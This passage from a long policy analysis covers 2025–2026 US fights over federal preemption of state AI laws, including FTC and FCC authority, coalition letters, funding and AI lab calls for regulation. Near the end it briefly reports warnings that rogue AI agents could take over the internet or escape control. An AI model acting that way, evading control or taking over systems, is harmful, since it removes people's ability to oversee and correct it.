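| Americans for Prosperity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A group's absence from Cruz's lists, like other missing signatures, is weak evidence of dissent. R Street is on neither list, yet its senior fellow Thierer defended the moratorium while Congress was debating it. R Street's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* also praised the sandbox bill. The Center for Data Innovation isn't on the moratorium list either, but it called the Senate vote "a major setback".

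TechFreedom's own writing also suggests that it supports preemption. In October 2025 James Dunstan, Szóka and Jung told the White House science office that preempting "intrusive and potentially destructive" state AI laws was necessary, and they cited Frazier and Thierer's defence of the moratorium in a footnote. In the same comments they asked for a federal regulatory sandbox, seven weeks after Cruz unveiled one. But Cruz's second list covered his whole framework, so a group could want a sandbox and still have reasons to stay off the list. TechFreedom is not known to have explained its absence from any of the three documents.

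In the January letter, the signers credited President Trump with "foresight" on AI and praised his "steadfast commitment" to American leadership. TechFreedom might have found that passage hard to sign. Nine days later, Jung published an article calling Trump's executive order on state AI laws "deceptive". The article shows a real disagreement about the order, but it doesn't prove that the praise kept TechFreedom from signing.

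### What the FCC and the FTC may do

Trump had issued the order on 11 December 2025, after Congress failed to act. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) describes it as directing several agencies to challenge and preempt state AI laws. The Justice Department was to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws and declare the states that have them ineligible for certain broadband funds. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The FTC was to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that make companies alter their models' truthful outputs.

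NetChoice applauded the order the same day. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* was also favourable, as its title indicates. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which signed the January letter, stressed in *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025) that responsibility ultimately lay with Congress.

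TechFreedom had already rejected the FCC's part in this. In the October comments, Dunstan, Szóka and Jung argued that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. The FCC's authority covers communication by wire and radio, and an AI system doesn't need a communications network. Even if it uses one, they wrote, that gives the FCC no more power over AI than trucks carrying vegetables on highways give the Department of Transportation over farming. A federal appeals court had blocked an earlier FCC rule meant to stop people copying television broadcasts because no statute authorized it. The FCC has also long declined to regulate streaming services such as Netflix, which put far more obvious demands on networks than AI does. The Institute for Law & AI likewise sees a major obstacle to using communications law against state AI laws.

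The FTC's powers are broader, so the question is harder. Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, started from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 5 does not expressly preempt state law. Nor does it occupy the field, since every state has its own consumer protection law and the FTC often helps states enforce it. Section 5 can therefore preempt a state law only if the two directly conflict, meaning that the state requires the deception that Section 5 forbids.

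Jung found no such state law in effect. Conservatives had complained about "woke AI" after Google's Gemini produced images of Black founding fathers, but those images resulted from Google's training decisions, not a state's. The order's only example was Colorado's AI Act, which banned "algorithmic discrimination" and had not yet taken effect. The administration thought the act might force models to give false results. Colorado could answer that it wanted models to stop repeating the distortions of past hiring and lending decisions. Jung thought this dispute was difficult to settle in the abstract. Jung also thought the FTC would need a formal rule to preempt anything, with public comment and evidence that the deception was widespread. Making such a rule could take years. *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also predicted an "uphill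 battle" for preemption by policy statement.

In March, TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026) counted thirteen FTC cases on AI and again pointed to the lack of court rulings in them. The agency's earlier policy statements had summarised settled law, but there was no settled law in this area. TechFreedom also reminded the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, that he had objected in 2024 to an agency making de facto rules through a nonbinding statement.

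TechFreedom wanted the result the order was meant to achieve, so its objection to the method is good evidence that it takes limits on agency power seriously. The objection is also practical, because if the FTC claims a power that courts later deny, companies that relied on the claim are still subject to state law.

### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC missed its March deadline, then published a draft on 1 July and asked for comments, as TechFreedom had urged. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC said that deliberately steering a model ideologically could be deceptive, but that hallucinations, the false outputs that result from technical limits, would not be. The draft also treats Colorado's AI Act as impliedly preempted wherever it conflicts with Section 5. Tech Policy Press'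 *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* found no meaningful argument for preemption in the draft and called the draft a fairly aggressive theory for regulating AI models.

Szóka, Jung and Santana Boulton concentrated on that theory in their comments of 31 July. They argued that a chatbot's answers are mostly non-commercial speech, and that the FTC can't judge whether a company kept a promise of accuracy without deciding what is accurate. The agency had declined to do this in 2004, when activists asked it to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". The comments dismissed xAI's claim that its chatbot Grok is "truth-seeking" as puffery, a boast too vague to prove false.

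They also attacked the FTC's evidence about what consumers expect. The agency had relied on a finding that 8.7% of users of Anthropic's Claude check important facts, and inferred that the others trust the system to serve their objectives. The comments point out that users who don't check may just be busy or lazy. The FTC suggested that companies could avoid liability by disclosing their models' other priorities, but TechFreedom considered this compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

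In its comments, TechFreedom accepted that the FTC has power over hidden advertising in a chatbot's answers and over some specific health claims. But the comments weaken the group's usual claim that existing law already regulates AI. If the FTC's ban on deception doesn't reach most of what a chatbot tells people, existing law covers less than that claim implies.

Bilal Sayyed, TechFreedom's senior competition counsel, filed separate comments. In the press release, Sayyed says that consumers deserve to know when a company has designed an AI system to pursue objectives other than those it disclosed. He called this a "sound goal" and thought the FTC could fix the draft by following its 1983 policy on deception. Szóka and his co-authors saw a constitutional problem that better drafting would not remove.

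NetChoice (2026) filed its comments the same day. It praised the administration and the order, and called the draft a commendable step. But it reached the same legal conclusion about preemption as TechFreedom. It argued that a nonbinding statement can't displace state law, that Section 5 has no preemption provision, and that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. It also pointed out that the Department of Justice relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments, not preemption, when it challenged Colorado's law.

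NetChoice wanted much more from the FTC than TechFreedom, which mainly wanted the agency to stay out of judging speech. NetChoice asked for protection for companies that obey state laws in good faith, an exemption for safety measures, and a clear distinction between companies that develop models and those that build products with them. It also proposed that the FTC send Congress a report recommending express preemption. Granting these requests would help NetChoice's members whether or not Congress acted.

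By the summer of 2026, TechFreedom's view of agency power no longer set it apart from NetChoice, though TechFreedom had reached that view early and never praised the order. Some defenders of state regulation shared the view. The privacy group EPIC (2026) told the FTC that the agency lacked authority to preempt state laws, and EFF, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. But EPIC wanted to keep the state laws that TechFreedom wants Congress to override.

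### Deadlock in Congress

By June 2026 Jung had become pessimistic about preemption. The Department of Justice was the only agency to have met its March deadline under the executive order, by setting up a task force to sue states. It won quickly in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, the department joined two weeks later, and the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court fully blocked enforcement three days later, and Colorado's legislators moved to replace the act with a narrower one.

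Jung did not think this could be repeated everywhere. A lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, the challenger must prove the law is unconstitutional, and in Colorado the department had depended on a private company to sue first. Broad preemption therefore had to come from Congress, where Jung thought the 99–1 vote had stalled momentum until the White House asked for legislation in March.

The most serious attempt was the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the 269-page discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would bar states from regulating model development for three years. This bar is much narrower than the moratorium, and it covers the area where Fu and Phillips-Robins found the federal case strongest. The draft would leave generally applicable state laws in place.

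These concessions did not win over the critics. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft as a basis for discussion, and its co-chair Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, denounced any attempt to preempt the states. Anthropic wanted courts to read the preemption narrowly and resolve ambiguities in favour of the states. After arguing against a patchwork for more than a year, Jung concluded that one "seems inevitable".

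The forecast has held up so far. In July, members of the House introduced a separate bill that includes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to the Great American AI Act. Meanwhile, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, reported that state legislators had retreated from broad bills and were returning with targeted ones, on matters such as chatbots that talk to children and employers' use of AI. A patchwork of such laws would burden companies less than fifty versions of Colorado's original act, though they would still have to keep track of it.

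TechFreedom's latest known statements on preemption are its July comments and the press release about them. In November, Londono of Cato advised the new Congress to pass light-touch rules and cited the presidential veto, which gives opponents of regulation some leverage. But a veto can't produce preemption, which requires a statute, and a statute outside the budget process usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. If neither side gives way, the state laws remain in force. In early December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covered a panel where a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over whether Congress should override those laws.

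## How these groups compare with AI safety advocates

Campaigners for AI safety laws also work in coalitions. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund want laws against severe harm from advanced AI, but most of the organisations that sign letters with them have other priorities, such as protecting children online. The safety campaigners and TechFreedom's allies disagree about what the law should prevent and who should have to prove what, but they have sometimes taken the same side.

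### Harm and the burden of proof

Encode defended SB 1047 as protection against AI-made bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also warns of slower damage from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that if governments hand more decisions to such systems, it will be harder to tell who is accountable, and the public may lose trust. ARI thinks the same technology could instead make public services more efficient with good policy.

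Little of this would meet TechFreedom's test of concrete harm, since nobody can sue over a gradual loss of accountability. The two sides are closer on fraud. Both want the law to apply, but they disagree about whether existing law is enough.

The two sides also place the burden of proof differently. Under the "Innovator's Presumption" that R Street and its co-signers proposed in 2024, the government would have to show that an innovation is harmful before restricting it. SB 1047 would have made developers assess a model before release and withhold it if an unreasonable risk remained. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were among that bill's sponsors, the California term for outside groups that help write a bill and campaign for it.

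David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, wants to keep AI companies in check through product liability instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). A company could then release what it liked but would pay if its product injured someone. This is a coherent alternative to a safety law, but TechFreedom's allies have tried to weaken it. The signers of the RAISE Act letter objected to liability for what third parties do with a model, and the Abundance Institute wants a statute to limit it. A developer that needs no approval and faces little liability has little legal reason to be careful. Product liability is not necessarily lenient, either. Constantin notes that the European Union also chose it, with strict rules that take effect on 9 December 2026.

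### Lawsuits, elections and money

Both camps write letters and go to court. TechFreedom files amicus briefs, while NetChoice also sues states directly, including California. Among the safety advocates, Encode filed a brief in December 2024 supporting Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company.

Election spending involves much larger sums. As a charity, TechFreedom may not support or oppose candidates, but parts of the AI industry do, through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. In *COALITION LETTER* (2026), The Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups urged Democratic members of Congress to disavow an endorsement from one super PAC, Leading the Future. They accused it of taking over $50 million from Trump's allies at the top of OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and of wanting to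 override state laws that protect children and workers. That sum is about thirty times what TechFreedom spent in 2024, though no link between TechFreedom and Leading the Future has come to light.

The safety side also has election money. ARI's president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, helps lead Public First, a rival network of political committees. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, part of that network. A large AI developer is therefore paying for campaigns on the safety side too, so "Big Tech against the public" describes the fight poorly.

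ARI, at least, is bigger than TechFreedom. According to Siviq, which publishes data from tax filings, ARI spent $2.59 million in 2024 and TechFreedom spent $1.70 million. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is $1.5 million a year, more than half of what ARI spent in 2024. No donor is known to cover as large a share of TechFreedom's spending, although its donors are harder to identify.

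Critics have accused Open Philanthropy of a conflict of interest because of its ties to leading AI companies. Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, called it misguided to think that its funders or grantees were after money, and said that it also funds many AI policy groups that don't share its concern about catastrophe. Levine answered the charge of profiteering, but not the separate worry that a rich funder can make one opinion much more prominent than it would otherwise be. That worry applies equally to Koch money on the other side.

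Neither camp is fully open about how much money it receives. Chamber of Progress's founder would not say what its partners pay. The head of Horizon, a nonprofit that funds technology fellows in Congress, did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy, its first funder.

### The letters against preemption

ARI and Encode had their biggest success against the moratorium. In June 2025, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) asked Congress to drop it. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* lists ARI and Encode among the organisers, with Common Sense, the Transparency Coalition and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The lawmakers argued that states can respond to new problems faster than Congress, which had done nothing about privacy or social media for years. Two months earlier, Jung of TechFreedom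 had argued that states can't keep up with AI. Both may be right, since states could act faster than Congress and still be too slow for AI.

ARI was open to discussing limited preemption. In MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, Carson said there was room to debate overriding "a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress also passed a federal framework. He objected that the moratorium was too broad and offered no federal rules in return. This position is fairly close to Fu and Phillips-Robins' view, and it means ARI and TechFreedom disagree more about the terms of a national law than about whether to have one.

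LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes an attempt, after the Senate's vote, to add preemption to the annual defence bill. It predicts that any new moratorium would need some substantive federal policy attached to have a realistic chance of passing.

In February 2026 ARI and 29 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders for the thirtieth anniversary of Section 230. They accepted that the law had been important to the early internet but said it had let platforms escape responsibility for foreseeable harm. Broad preemption, they said, would repeat the mistake for AI on a far larger scale. TechFreedom, which organised a letter to protect Section 230, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the law. The comparison is also imperfect, because Section 230 blocks lawsuits over other people's content, whereas a preemption law could override AI-specific statutes and still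 let victims sue under general state law. How much protection would disappear depends on the preemption law's text.

Most of the 30 signers were child-safety or consumer groups, or critics of the technology industry. Issue One, which traced NetChoice's grant to Patriot Voices, signed the letter, so it is a party to this dispute as well as a source on it. The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed too. The letter covers workplace surveillance, though no trade union signed it, and it does not mention bioweapons or loss of control over AI. The safety groups made room for more signers by leaving out their most distinctive concern, much as TechFreedom did in 2023 by leaving open whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers.

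The June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act had more than 130 signers. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026) quotes a passage in which they said they did not oppose a national approach but wanted a federal "floor", a minimum that states could exceed, and no "ceiling". TechFreedom's complaint about the patchwork of state laws also applies to a floor, because companies would still have to follow fifty sets of additions to it.

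| Letter | Signers | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against S. 1993, December 2023 | 14 organisations | One senator blocked the bill |
| Against SB 1047, August 2024 | 8 organisations | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| Against the RAISE Act, May 2025 | 8 organisations and one individual | Hochul signed it after negotiations |
| Against the moratorium, June 2025 | 260 state lawmakers | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
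| For temporary preemption, January 2026 | 43 | Congress has not passed it |
| Against broad preemption, February 2026 | 30 organisations | Congress has not passed it |
| Against the Great American AI Act, June 2026 | More than 130 organisations | It has not become law |

These numbers don't show how much influence each group had. Eight organisations opposed SB 1047 and eight opposed the RAISE Act, with opposite results. Most bills fail whether or not anyone writes a letter, so a letter opposing a bill will usually seem to have worked. The 260 lawmakers were also not the only opponents of the moratorium, since 40 state attorneys general had written against it a month earlier.

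The totals depend on how the groups are counted. Counting each chamber of commerce separately would raise Cruz's list of the moratorium's supporters from 41 to about 240, close to the number of lawmakers who opposed it. The lawmakers' party balance probably mattered more than their number, because it made it somewhat easier for Republican senators to vote against a proposal from their own party.

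### Where the camps cross

On 29 July 2024 Encode, ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed a letter with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and 42 others. They asked the leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees to write the US AI Safety Institute into law. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can't regulate anyone, and it worked with companies on voluntary standards. The signers' argument was largely commercial. They said businesses were holding back from AI because they were unsure of the risks, and that trusted standards would encourage adoption.

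The Center for Data Innovation also signed the July letter. Six weeks earlier, one of its staff had signed the June letter against SB 1047, which preceded the August letter that TechFreedom joined. The Business Software Alliance, which opposed the RAISE Act the following May, also signed the July letter. These companies and trade groups could support safety research and voluntary standards while opposing legal duties. TechFreedom did not sign the July letter, although it recommends voluntary standards as part of its light-touch approach.

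The camps agreed again in 2026, over a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department ended its contracts with Anthropic and labelled it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors. ARI warned in Rocco's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk* that the move could "stifle American innovators", wording that TechFreedom might have used.

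Anthropic sued over the designation, and on 17 June Cato and Chamber of Progress joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), EFF and the First Amendment Lawyers Association in an amicus brief supporting the company. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) argues that Anthropic's developers chose the values and limits that shape Claude's answers, so those choices are protected expression and the government can't order the company to change them. It also argues that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. As evidence of the motive, the Cato Institute cites Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement, which criticised the company's "ideological whims" and "virtue signaling".

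The retaliation argument is safer for supporters of safety laws than the argument that a developer's design choices are protected speech, which a company could also use against a state that required safeguards. A court might treat a rule against helping to make weapons differently from a demand to remove safeguards, but a ruling that adopted the brief's reasoning would still give opponents of regulation a useful precedent. TechFreedom did not sign the brief and is not known to have taken a position on the case. Its 2025 advice to the administration that the First Amendment protects AI companies suggests that it might side with Anthropic.

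R Street's Thierer and the Abundance Institute's Chilson defended Anthropic in a related dispute that month. They said their objection to an "escalation of government intervention" held even for readers who disagreed with Anthropic's regulatory strategy (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, 2026). In October, Londoño, writing for Cato, argued that the government's power to punish AI companies needs clear limits as urgently as the companies do (*We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, 2026).

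Londoño has also criticised the government for secrecy about safety. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, he attacks a voluntary White House testing scheme whose results nobody publishes. He raises two questions that a safety campaigner could have asked: how the public will know that a model has no serious risk of escaping control, and whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable after passing the government's tests.

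### The laboratories ask for regulation

The people who run the leading AI companies have moved towards the safety groups. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and warned that rogue AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps within six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call the same day, though Hassabis said the details needed work. Musk's company xAI had sued to block Colorado's AI Act five months earlier.

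Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. He still opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would probably let authoritarian states get ahead. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next, and that the government could have authority to block training or releases. The proposal goes well beyond SB 1047, which left developers to judge whether their own models were safe to release.

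The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed requiring laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. Safety groups also want laboratories to bear the burden of proof. Yet Alphabet, where Hassabis is chief scientist, belongs to NetChoice, and CCIA represents Google. An executive can endorse regulation in general while the company's trade associations oppose the particular bills that lawmakers vote on.

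Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that those costs are too high for the many small custom models businesses use. Nick Gillespie gave an older example in Reason that June, citing Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 statement to Congress that a company as large as Facebook has the resources to follow new rules, while a smaller one may struggle.

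The charge is plausible as a warning about bad drafting. A law can exempt small models, as SB 1047 and SB 53 did, so that most of the cost falls on the companies asking for regulation. But an exemption can also leave risky models unregulated. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, and Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047.

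The laboratories' motives are harder to judge. In September Sacks dared them to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their call was a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) makes the same challenge in its title. Anthropic has partly met it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new model to build its successors. These delays are a real sacrifice for a company that had just gone public, but 14 days is far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone. His explanation is that only a law can make every company comply. A company that waits alone may fall behind, so reluctance to wait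 is weak evidence of insincerity.

Some critics who are not libertarians also distrust the AI laboratories. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He concluded that the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Sacks came to nearly the opposite conclusion about government. He told CBS News that safety was the developers' job and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).
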